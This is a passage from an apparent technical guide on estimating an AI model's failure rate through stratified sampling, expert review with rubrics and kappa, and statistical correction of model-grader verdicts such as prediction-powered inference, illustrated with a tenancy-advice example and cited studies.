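Active sampling compares less favorably with simple stratification than with uniform sampling. At a budget of 250 reviews per system, Liu, Zou and colleagues found that a version of the robust method had lower error than its own uniform control for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems. But it had lower error than proportional sampling from ten strata for only four systems, and a version of the original method had lower error than proportional sampling for seven. The robust method also exceeded its budget in about 48%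 of runs, because it controls only the expected number of reviews.

Liu, Liu and colleagues came to prefer strata after trying a separate selection probability for each question. They used a small language model's uncertainty to choose test questions for a larger one. With separate probabilities, the estimates were no better than with uniform sampling, even after they changed the measure of uncertainty. The small model was sometimes confident about questions that were hard for the larger one, and the huge weights on those questions dominated the results.

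Researchers sorted questions into five strata by semantic entropy and used an approximate version of Neyman allocation to decide how many to label from each. On four benchmarks, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. The benchmarks had answers that software could check, so the saving may differ for open-ended conversations.

Their formula also adds 0.75 to an estimate of $S_h$ that can never exceed 0.5, so apart from rounding, no question could have more than 1.67 times another's chance of selection. In one test with 100 labels, the method had lower error than the theoretical optimum. Only chance or rounding can explain that, so small differences between the allocation rules in these tests are weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

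The illustrative company could sensibly start with proportional sampling from a few strata, with extra reviews in the high-consequence stratum. It could try active sampling later, once it has enough expert verdicts to test whether the grader's uncertainty predicts its mistakes.

### How weighted samples go wrong

A wrong weight can produce a plausible failure rate, so the company needs to check the weights. It can start by adding up the weights of all the reviewed conversations. In the 400, 200 and 400 sample, they add up to exactly one million, the number of conversations in the month. The weighted sample should also roughly reproduce other totals the company already knows, such as the number of legal questions.

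These checks can expose lost or mistaken probabilities. Suppose the company also reviews 10% of the 1,460 answers that users liked but a model grader failed, all in the remaining stratum. Experts find about 70 failures among these 146 answers. Each answer had about a 10% chance of review, so its weight should be about 10, and the 70 failures represent 700. If the company hasn't recorded why it chose these answers, an analyst may give them the stratum's usual weight of 2,000. The 70 failures then count as 140,000, and the weights add up to about 1.29 million. If an engineer picked conversations by hand, their chances of selection are unknown, so the company should leave them out of the estimate.

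Extreme weights are harder to spot because they can still add up to the correct total. To check for them, the company can remove the review with the largest weight and recalculate the overall rate. In the 400, 200 and 400 sample, one verdict in the remaining stratum changes that rate by about 0.2 percentage points. If one verdict can change it by ten points, the floor was too low. Capping the weights afterwards makes the estimate steadier but biases it, so raising the floor before the next draw is better.

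Reading several conversations from one user can make the margin of error look too small. For convenience, the company might pick 200 users and read five conversations from each. But each user tends to ask about similar things, so if one answer fails, the others for that user are more likely to fail too. If verdicts on the same user's conversations have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large as for 1,000 separate draws, and the standard error is 1.9 points instead of 1.26. Failures bunched among a few users are a sign of this problem. Drawing conversations individually avoids it in the estimate for the month being measured, but a forecast for next month is still less certain if a few heavy users supply much of the traffic.

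Redefining the strata after drawing the sample causes a different error. Suppose an updated classifier moves 30,000 conversations from the remaining stratum into the high-consequence one, and the answers in half of them are failures. The enlarged stratum has 80,000 conversations and a true failure rate of 37.5%. About 15 of the moved conversations are already in the sample. An analyst who pools them with the original 400 without weighting them gets a failure rate of 31%, because each of the 15 counts the same as each of the 400, even though it represents 2,000 conversations instead of 125. The company can still use the new groups if every review keeps its weight from the original draw.

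Changing the number of reviews in response to early results also biases the estimate. Suppose 10% of the answers in a stratum fail, and the company reviews ten of them, stopping if it finds no failures and reviewing 90 more otherwise. It will stop with an estimate of zero about 35% of the time, and its average estimate will be 6.9%. The average is too low because the company adds more reviews only when the first ten include a failure, so it corrects high early estimates but not estimates of zero. When Liu, Zou and colleagues used pilot results to set the allocation and then pooled all the reviews, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

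Finally, reviewers may skip hard cases. Suppose they leave out 40 of the 400 high-consequence conversations because the law or the medicine is too complicated, and 24 of those 40 are failures. The other 360 contain 96 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 26.7% instead of 30%. If the company keeps the 40 on the list as unjudged, it knows that the sample's failure rate lies between 24% and 34%, and it can send them to someone better qualified.

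## Running expert review

In the sample of 400, 200 and 400 conversations, each verdict in the remaining stratum represents 2,000 conversations. If a reviewer passes one bad answer there, the month's estimate will be 2,000 failures too low, and weighting can't correct the error. Reviewers will make some mistakes, so the company needs a procedure that reduces them and shows how many remain.

### Choosing reviewers

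The tenant's answer should go to someone who knows tenancy law in her country. A tax lawyer, or a tenancy lawyer from somewhere with shorter notice periods, might find one month's notice plausible. Software can label each sampled conversation by subject and country and send it to a matching pool of reviewers. It should assign conversations at random within the pool. Otherwise a strict reviewer might get most of the new version's answers and make that version look worse than the old one.

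Experts judging outside their field may avoid stating a preference. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 scenarios "comparable" instead of choosing, and most of those were outside gastroenterology. On the other 19, the three physicians agreed much more.

HealthBench, a set of test conversations about health that OpenAI released in 2025, gives less support for matching reviewers to cases by specialty. Physicians judged whether answers met written criteria, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found no sign that physicians disagreed less about cases in their own specialty. But the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since two tax lawyers could easily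 agree that one month is enough and both be wrong.

A professional title doesn't show that someone can review well. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI tested models on work from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, training and a quiz. A company could give reviewers a similar quiz, using answers it already knows to be right or wrong.

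### What to hide and what to show

Reviewers shouldn't see the user's rating, the model version or the reason the company picked the conversation. A thumbs-up would suggest the answer was good, which is what they have to check. A reviewer who knows which version is new may judge it more kindly or more harshly. One who knows a classifier flagged the conversation will probably look harder for a failure, which would exaggerate the differences between strata. Mixing all the strata in one queue prevents this.

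The user's next message can also reveal the rating. If the tenant wrote "Thanks, that's a relief!", the reviewer knows she was pleased. It is better for the reviewer to read only up to the answer, record a verdict on correctness, and then read the rest, which may show whether the task succeeded.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), one of the six clinicians had helped design the simulated users and knew how much risk each was supposed to show. The researchers left that clinician's ratings out of their analyses of risk and realism.

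Hiding which model wrote an answer is hard. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but graders might still have recognised OpenAI's em dashes or Claude's habit of writing in the first person, and Grok's answers sometimes included its name. Editing out these clues would change the answers being reviewed. The company can instead ask reviewers to guess the version after giving their verdicts, and check whether the guesses are better than chance.

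Reviewers also need to see enough of the conversation to judge it. Borgohain and Mariathas found that HealthBench physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user's request was ambiguous or lacked important facts, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Missing facts therefore seem to cause more disagreement than medical uncertainty does, although these categories explained only about 3% of the variation.

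Some of the missing facts are elsewhere in the log, such as the tenant's country in an earlier message, and reviewers should be given those. If the user never provided a fact, the criteria should cover how the assistant should respond without it, usually by asking for it. The lawyers in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) criticised chatbots for failing to ask for relevant facts as well as for giving poor advice.

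### A rubric applied to a wrong answer

A rubric is a written list of criteria that every reviewer applies in the same order. Suppose the tenant has named her country, and the assistant replies: "Good news, one month is all you need! Send your landlord a dated letter, keep a copy, and you can hand back the keys at the end of next month." A short rubric could work as follows.

| Step | Question | Verdict on this answer |
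|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there enough information to judge? | Yes, she named her country |
| 2 | Are the claims that the user would rely on correct? Give a source. | No, the tenancy statute requires three months |
| 3 | Did the assistant ask for missing facts and warn of serious risks? | No, it didn't ask what kind of lease she has |
| 4 | Does the answer cover what the user asked? | Yes, it gives a period and explains how to give notice |
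| 5 | How much harm could an error do: none, minor, serious or severe? | Serious, two months' rent |
| 6 | How clear and well written is it, from 1 to 5? | 5 |

An answer fails if it gets a "no" at step 2, 3 or 4, whatever its score for style. Reviewers must look up the law before judging the writing, because a fluent answer can seem reliable to experts as well as users. Naming the source stops reviewers from relying on memory and lets someone else check the verdict.

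Adding up points would be less strict. Suppose the right notice period earned five points, an explanation of how to give notice two, clarity two and warmth one. The answer with the wrong notice period would get five out of ten, the same score as an answer that got the period right and did nothing else.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each HealthBench criterion is worth positive or negative points, and that the reviewer records whether the answer met it. Good features can therefore offset a mistake. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, but an answer could meet 10 and still contain a dangerous error. Points are useful for comparing models, but a company that wants to count failures needs some criteria on which a mistake fails the answer, regardless of the points it earns on others.

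The criteria should also cover what an answer must not contain, because reviewers who check only for required content would not penalise an answer for including an invented law. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of those criteria described content to avoid.

Recording severity separately keeps a wrong date from counting as much as a fatal dose. The company can also use the severity ratings as weights, for example to count one dangerous failure as ten ordinary ones.

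A "cannot tell" option keeps reviewers from recording uncertainty as a verdict. The gastroenterologist marked 22 scenarios "comparable", which made them look like ties, but the researchers attribute those verdicts to limited confidence outside the specialty. A reviewer who has to choose between pass and fail may similarly pass an answer because nothing in it looks wrong. Answers marked "cannot tell" stay in the sample as unjudged until someone can judge them.

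### Double rating and kappa

The company can have two reviewers independently judge some of the answers, say 200, to find out how much a verdict depends on who gives it.

| | Second reviewer fails it | Second reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer fails it | 30 | 10 |
| First reviewer passes it | 10 | 150 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But two reviewers who failed answers at random would also agree quite often, because most answers pass. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level:

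$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each reviewer fails 20% of the answers and passes 80%, so by chance they would both fail 4% and both pass 64%, which makes $p_e$ 68%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The reviewers achieved about two thirds of the agreement possible beyond chance. With only 200 answers, the true value could plausibly be from 0.56 to 0.82.

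The estimated failure rate is 15% if the company counts only answers that both reviewers failed, and 25% if it also counts the 20 that only one of them failed.

When two reviewers disagree, a third expert adjudicates after reading both reviewers' reasons and sources, without their names. The two reviewers can also discuss the case, but the company should save their original verdicts first, because kappa is meaningful only for verdicts reached independently.

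Disagreements between reviewers can also show that a criterion is vague. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two annotators judged whether a medical chatbot had told patients when to seek further care. They agreed on 55 of 60 conversations, with a kappa of 0.83. The five disagreements were mostly about how strictly to apply the criterion, and the annotators settled them by discussion. They agreed every time on a more concrete question, whether the chatbot had asked about eye redness.

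The criteria that matter most can be the hardest to agree on. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored triage chatbots, which advise patients how urgently they need care, from 1 to 6. They gave identical scores for medical jargon 90% of the time but for diagnostic accuracy only 25% of the time, though their accuracy scores were within one point in 77.5% of cases. A clearly defined pass-or-fail question would probably have produced fewer disagreements than six grades. But a company shouldn't replace a hard question with an easy one just to raise kappa. Reviewers would readily agree on whether the answer to the tenant cites a law, but that doesn't show whether the law supports the answer.

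#### When kappa is low despite high agreement

Kappa can be close to zero even when reviewers nearly always agree. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked a model's labels for health questions. They agreed on 92% to 95% of the labels, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. The paper attributes this to the "kappa paradox": when reviewers pass almost every label, chance agreement is so high that they have little room to exceed it.

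Suppose two reviewers both pass 189 of 200 answers, both fail one and disagree on the other ten, with each reviewer failing five. They agree 95% of the time, but kappa is only 0.14. The low kappa matters if the company wants to count failures, because when one of these reviewers fails an answer, the other does so only one time in six, compared with three times in four in the earlier example. The company should therefore publish all four counts along with kappa.

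#### Which answers to double-rate

Getting a second opinion only on the failures saves money, but it biases the estimate because reviewers can then overturn a mistaken "fail" and never a mistaken "pass".

Suppose a simple random sample of 1,000 answers contains 200 failures. Reviewers mistakenly pass 10% of the failures and fail 5% of the 800 good answers, so they record 180 real failures and 40 false ones, a rate of 22%. If second reviewers check only those 220 and remove the 40 false ones, the rate falls to 18%, below the true rate of 20%, because nobody rechecks the 20 failures that the first reviewers passed. The company should therefore choose answers for double rating at random. It can also get a second opinion on every severe failure before acting on it, as long as it leaves that opinion out of the estimate.

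### What expert reviews have found

For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed a part of the data in which physicians judged whether 29,511 answers met particular criteria, usually with two physicians for each. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases. About 77% of the verdicts were favourable, so two physicians would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, and the observed agreement gives a kappa of just under 0.4.

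Differences in how strictly physicians grade explain little of this disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual graders, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 points. A company with similar data would gain little by replacing its harshest reviewers.

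A HealthBench score can't serve as a failure rate, because models wrote most of its conversations. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that physicians brought to ChatGPT, and three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly revised the criteria for each conversation. But it deliberately over-represents difficult cases, and about a third of its conversations are attempts to make the model fail. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length, since longer answers can influence automatic grading.

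The best system scored higher than physicians who answered the same questions in their own specialty, with internet access and as much time as they wanted. The company that makes the system also made the test, and a physician who writes briefly may miss points without making an error. Still, the result is a reason for reviewers to find a source that contradicts an answer before failing it, rather than fail it just because it differs from what they would have said.

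Expert review of an assistant in daily use is less common. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during visits to a chain of clinics in Nairobi and flags moderate concerns and safety problems. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing about the tool or the study. About a quarter of the visits had two raters. Although the researchers had trained the physicians and given them an example of every score, the raters' agreement on whether there had been an error was low, with a kappa of only 0.22 to 0.29.

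The physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Low agreement undermines this comparison less than it undermines the error rates themselves. Because the physicians didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their random mistakes would tend to make the difference look smaller. In the example above, reviewers who miss 10% of failures and wrongly fail 5% of good answers would measure a true rise in the failure rate from 20% to 22% as a rise from 22% to 23.7%.

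Clinicians rated 12.5% of the tool's messages, and 94.5% of their ratings were thumbs-up. The physicians found treatment errors in 33.6% of visits where the tool's final assessment of the treatment was green, and in 68.1% where it was red. The colours were therefore informative, but "no concerns" was often wrong by the physicians' standard. The 94.5% and 33.6% aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians rated messages and the physicians rated visits, and the low kappa makes the 33.6% uncertain. Still, the thumbs ratings alone would not have revealed the problem, even though these users had medical training.

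Before that study, the clinics' own quality team had scored 100 randomly selected cases from an earlier version of the tool. The team found no harmful advice, but one case had too little documentation to judge. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of all that version's cases could still have included harmful advice.

### Experts and lay people judging the same answers

The best evidence on how lay ratings differ from expert ones is in medicine and emotional support. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave five physicians and ten lay people the same 90 answers to medical questions from the internet, without saying which of three models had written them. The physicians rated one model clearly higher for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people liked all three about equally. Lay people found that model's answers harder to understand when physicians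 considered them more accurate. For another model, lay people had more trust in the answers that physicians considered more accurate.

The study is small, and the two groups answered different questions. Lay people rated ease of understanding, trustworthiness and whether they could act on the answer, but not accuracy. A thumbs-up reflects roughly the same judgments, so the comparison is fair for a company that treats thumbs as a measure of quality.

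*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared expert and lay ratings of emotional support on three qualities, labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. On the scales in the table, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Ratings compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Two lay people | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Average lay rating and average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

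The figures for two lay people use a slightly different statistic from the others. Even so, lay people clearly agreed with each other much less than experts did. Their averaged ratings agreed moderately well with the experts' ratings, and on Endorse about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But an answer in a real product rarely gets several ratings to average.

Lay people can also notice some differences between answers but completely miss one that experts see. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), participants rated answers that experts had judged perfect no differently from those judged imperfect, though they rated one of the four models well below the others. They were rating how confident they felt and how hard the advice would be to follow, so an incomplete answer could score well if its steps were easy.

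Evidence is more limited outside health. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) found that people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, though by small margins. The study doesn't show whether people noticed errors, because it had no expert ratings of the same advice. In programming, the closest comparison is the small study of AI-written hints, in which researchers agreed with most of the rejections made by students, who had been able to run their code.

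Experts also like good presentation. In Patwardhan and colleagues' test, graders chose between pieces of work from their own occupation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially strong on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) reports that raters scored a human expert's legal advice below that of every AI model, and suggests that they may have rewarded detail over practical relevance. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants also preferred the models' answers to those of licensed therapists. These preferences may be justified, but they don't show that the preferred answers were correct. A company that asks experts only which answer they prefer will again be partly measuring presentation.

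### When experts are inconsistent or wrong

Experts don't always give the same case the same grade twice. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), six clinicians regraded 20 of their own cases from patients monitored at home. They gave the same grade 75.8% of the time on average, with individuals ranging from 55% to 95%. Two different clinicians agreed 59.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement between clinicians therefore comes from each clinician's own inconsistency.

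Tiredness may contribute, though the study didn't test this. A company can limit reviewing to a few hours a day and shuffle the queue so that one version's answers don't all come at the end. It can also put a few earlier conversations back in the queue to measure each reviewer's consistency.

Neither repeated reviews nor kappa can reveal a mistake that all the reviewers share. If parliament changed the notice period last month and none of the reviewers has heard, they will agree perfectly on the old rule. The company can catch such mistakes by mixing in test answers whose correct verdict it has already established. These also provide the two error rates needed to correct its estimate. In the earlier example, reviewers failed 22% of answers, missed 10% of failures and wrongly failed 5% of good answers. The corrected rate is (22 − 5) / (100 − 10 − 5), which is 20%. Test answers with an undisputed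 verdict are probably easier than ordinary ones, so the measured error rates will be too low and the correction incomplete.

### Choosing a better check

A second expert is most useful when the verdict rests on professional judgement, such as whether a set of symptoms needed urgent care. If two qualified reviewers still disagree after checking the sources, the company should record the answer as disputed and calculate the failure rate both with and without it. A third reviewer would break the tie but wouldn't settle a question that divides the profession.

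For code and agents, checking the result is usually better than asking another expert to read the answer. A reviewer can run a program against a thorough set of tests, or check the payment system to see whether an agent paid the bill. But evaluators' own tests can miss faults, as Wen and colleagues found, and the reviewer still has to know whether the user wanted the agent to act or only to prepare a draft.

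Only the tenant can say whether she sent the letter or had already agreed an earlier date with her landlord. She could report what happened in reply to a follow-up message a month later. The questions should be about events rather than satisfaction, because people can be content with bad advice. In the Nairobi study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed.

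Outcome data are also incomplete and affected by chance. The clinics' follow-up calls got answers for only about 39% of visits. Among those patients, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people recover from minor illnesses even after a treatment error, so the physicians' reviews could detect a difference that the calls could not.

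### What a review costs

Earlier examples allowed ten minutes per conversation. Fifteen is more realistic for many subjects, because reviewers need time to look up a source and record their reasons. At that rate, a first review of 1,000 answers takes 250 hours and a second review of 200 of them takes 50. The total of 300 hours is nearly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. At an illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the review costs $30,000, or $30 per answer.

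Adjudication and training add to the reviewing time. If reviewers disagree on 20 of the 200 double-rated answers and each disagreement takes half an hour to settle, adjudication takes ten hours. Training ten reviewers for four hours each takes another 40. Complex work takes far longer to judge. Patwardhan and colleagues' experts took more than an hour on average to grade one comparison, and at that pace the 1,200 reviews would take over 1,200 hours.

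The company could instead use the 50 hours of second reviews to review 200 more answers. In a simple random sample, that would reduce the standard error from 1.26 to 1.15 points. The second reviews are still worth the time, because the reviewers in the earlier example were off by two points through their own mistakes, and more single reviews would never have revealed that error.

The expense becomes hard to justify when comparing versions. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500 answers from each version. With the same share of double rating, a single comparison takes 3,900 hours of expert time and costs $390,000.

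## Combining expert labels with cheaper signals and deciding on releases

Few companies would spend $390,000 on expert reviews every time they compared two versions of an assistant. A model grader can judge all of the month's million answers for far less, but it makes mistakes. The company can use expert verdicts on a small sample to estimate how large those mistakes are and correct for them.

The grader in an earlier example catches 70% of the illustrative assistant's failures and wrongly flags 10% of its good answers. It flags 140,000 failures and 80,000 good answers, or 22% of the month's answers. This is close to the true failure rate of 20% only because the failures it misses nearly cancel out the good answers it flags. If only 5% of the answers were failures, the same grader would flag 13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that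 an imperfect grader tends to make poor systems look better than they are and good systems look worse.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference takes the grader's average over all answers and adds the average gap between expert and grader on the reviewed ones:

$$\hat{f} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(y_i - g_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers in the month and $S$ is a random sample of $n$ answers that experts have reviewed. The grader's verdict $g_i$ is 1 if it flags answer $i$ and 0 if not, and the expert's verdict $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a good answer. In a stratified sample, each gap between the two verdicts gets the same weight as the expert's verdict.

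Suppose experts review 1,000 random answers and, by chance, the sample contains 215 failures instead of 200. Using the reviews alone, we would estimate a failure rate of 21.5%. But the grader flagged 22.9% of these answers and only 22% of the whole month's, which suggests that the sample contains slightly too many bad answers. The average gap between the expert labels and the grader's is 21.5 − 22.9 = −1.4 points, so the corrected estimate is 22 − 1.4 = 20.6%.

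The method is right on average even if the grader is very inaccurate, because the grader's bias is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. For example, a grader that flagged every answer would give a rate of 100% for the month and an average gap of −80 points, so the estimate would still be 20%.

A terrible grader can make the estimate less precise, though, because its random mistakes add to the chance variation in the sample. Most versions of the method therefore multiply the grader's verdicts by a weight, $\lambda$ (lambda):

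$$\hat{f} = \bar{y}_S + \lambda\,(\bar{g}_{\text{all}} - \bar{g}_S)$$

The first term is the experts' failure rate in the sample. The bracket is the difference between the grader's flag rate for the month and its flag rate in the sample. A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. For each of four graders, the table shows how many ordinary expert reviews 1,000 reviews would be worth in the illustrative month.

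| Failures caught | Good answers wrongly flagged | Worth at full weight | Worth at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 3,640 | 3,930 |
| 70% | 10% | 1,150 | 1,510 |
| 50% | 20% | 620 | 1,080 |
| 22% | 22% | 480 | 1,000 |

The last grader flags failures and good answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information and its best weight is zero. Giving it full weight would waste half the experts' work. Using the 70% grader at its best weight of 0.56 reduces the standard error from 1.26 to 1.03 points.

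### How many labels a grader saves

The share of reviews that a grader saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. For the 70% grader the correlation is 0.58, so it saves about a third. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) derive this rule in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* for comparisons between two systems, where the correlation is between the grader's score differences and the experts'. They tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored in full. They hid most of the human scores, drew small samples of the rest, and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true difference between two systems. Intervals from one language-model grader alone contained it only about 30% of the time. These intervals were very narrow because the grader had scored so many translations, but they were centered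 on the wrong value. Intervals that combined the same grader's scores with human scores contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

Combining human labels with automatic grades has saved only a modest number of labels on chatbot answers. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used about 16,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, 100 human choices were worth 120 to 125 without a grader, a saving of 17% to 20%. Other graders gave gains of 20% to 35%. In a separate test on proteins, the version that gave the model's predictions full weight did worse than laboratory measurements alone, as in the lower rows of the table, but the version with an adjustable weight did not.

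A company that already uses its best model to answer users is unlikely to have a grader like the one in the first row. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that a grader no better than the model it judges can at most double the value of the expert labels. The savings they found in practice were even smaller. Graders also make errors that more computing can't fix, such as failing to recognise some of the repairs prompted by users as improvements.

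The company may also have gained part of this benefit already by sorting conversations into strata. Liu, Zou and colleagues used a grader's scores both to stratify and to correct estimates on the same data. With ten strata based on score, each sampled in proportion to its size, the best correction reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Correction helped more when the strata were fewer and broader. The strata in the illustrative month are broad and depend on consequence and confidence rather than on a grader's verdict, so correction should still help.

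A grader can be reliable on recipes but unreliable on tenancy law. Stratified prediction-powered inference deals with this by measuring the gap between expert and grader separately in each group. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports considerably better confidence intervals than ordinary prediction-powered inference when the grader's accuracy differs between groups. But each group needs enough expert reviews to measure its gap, and Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test can be overconfident when the labelled sample is small.

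### Correcting for known error rates

There is an older correction that needs no expert reviews of the current month, provided the company already knows how often the grader is wrong. It is the one that corrected for reviewers' mistakes in the previous section. If the grader flags a share $p$ of all answers, catches a share $a$ of failures and wrongly flags a share $b$ of good answers, the failure rate is

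$$\hat{f} = \frac{p - b}{a - b}$$

With the grader from the example, this gives (22 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 20%.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction in a study of peer reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. It recognised 87.1% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched 3.2% of the non-matching pairs. With those error rates, a raw match rate of 20% stays at 20% after correction, but a raw rate of 5% falls to about 2%, because most of the apparent matches would be false. In the same way, when a company counts rare failures, many of those it finds can be false alarms even if its grader is good.

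Uncertainty in the error rates also makes the corrected figure less certain. Suppose the company estimates them from 1,000 random reviews, of which 200 are failures. The formula in Lee and colleagues then gives a standard error of about 1.8 points for the corrected failure rate. Estimating the failure rate directly from the experts' verdicts on those 1,000 answers would have given a standard error of 1.26 points, and prediction-powered inference would have given 1.03. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found prediction-powered inference more precise, according to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026).

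The older correction is attractive mainly because the company can reuse it. Once the company has measured the grader's error rates, it can run the grader on next month's answers, or on a new model's, without paying experts again. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model fails much more or less often than the old one, as long as the grader's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right.

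### Why last release's error rates mislead

That condition is easy to break. Suppose the grader flags 19% of a new version's answers. With the old error rates, the correction gives (19 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 15%, a five-point improvement. But if the new version's mistakes are better written and the grader now catches only half of them, the true figure is (19 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 22.5%. The assistant has got worse, even though both the raw and corrected flag rates have improved.

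Fiedler found an even larger error in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers, using two other models as graders. The table shows Gemma 3's actual lead in accuracy, in percentage points, and each method's estimate of it.

| Subject and grader | True difference | Raw grader | Corrected with shared error rates | Prediction-powered, with labels for each model |
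|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, the shared correction multiplied the raw grader's error by about 1.6 with Gemma 4 as the grader and by more than 2 with Mistral Large, and the true value fell well outside its confidence intervals. This happened because both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen 2.5's. We can summarize a grader by $a - b$, the share of failures it catches minus the share of good answers it wrongly flags, which is 60 points in the illustrative example. With the two graders, it was 38 and 53 points for Qwen 2.5's biology answers, but 9 and 18 for Gemma 3's. The correction divides by this difference, so when it is small, a small mistake in the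 error rates becomes a large one in the result.

Prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right in biology because it used labels from both models, but it exaggerated the size. With graders this weak, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than choosing whichever method gives the answer one prefers. In maths, the shared correction showed a clear difference between two models that were practically tied, even though the graders seemed about equally good at judging both.

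The company therefore has to measure the grader's error rates again for each release, on a random sample of the new version's answers. In the example, 1,000 reviews would include about 225 failures, enough to estimate the share that the grader catches to within about seven points, so a fall from 70% to 50% would be obvious. The company should use the same reviews for prediction-powered inference, which corrects the grader's failure rate by adding the average gap between the experts' labels and the grader's. Experts fail 22.5% of the new answers and the grader flags 19%, so the method adds 3.5 points to the grader's rate and estimates 22.5%.

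The sample needs to be random. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from conveniently available examples give the wrong correction if the grader is less accurate on high-risk content. For an assistant, such examples could be test questions left over from an earlier project.

Scaling up an automatic grader's failure rate to account for missed failures doesn't work when the grader flags nothing, because the result is still zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined agents that carry out transactions for customers, where the grader detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. In one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. The paper concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true rate unless people check some of the conversations.

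### Why thumbs can't replace the grader

Thumbs-down ratings cannot replace the grader's flags in these formulas. The formulas require a verdict on every answer, or at least on a random sample, and thumbs exist only for the answers that users chose to rate.

In the earlier example with mistaken complaints, users gave 7,000 thumbs-down and 8,600 thumbs-up, so 44.9% of all thumbs were down. Suppose experts check the rated answers and measure the users' error rates exactly, finding that users gave a thumbs-down to 83.3% of the failures they rated and 20.8% of the good answers they rated. Correcting for these errors gives a failure rate of (44.9 − 20.8) / (83.3 − 20.8), or about 38%. That is correct for the 15,600 rated answers, but the failure rate for all one million answers is 20%.

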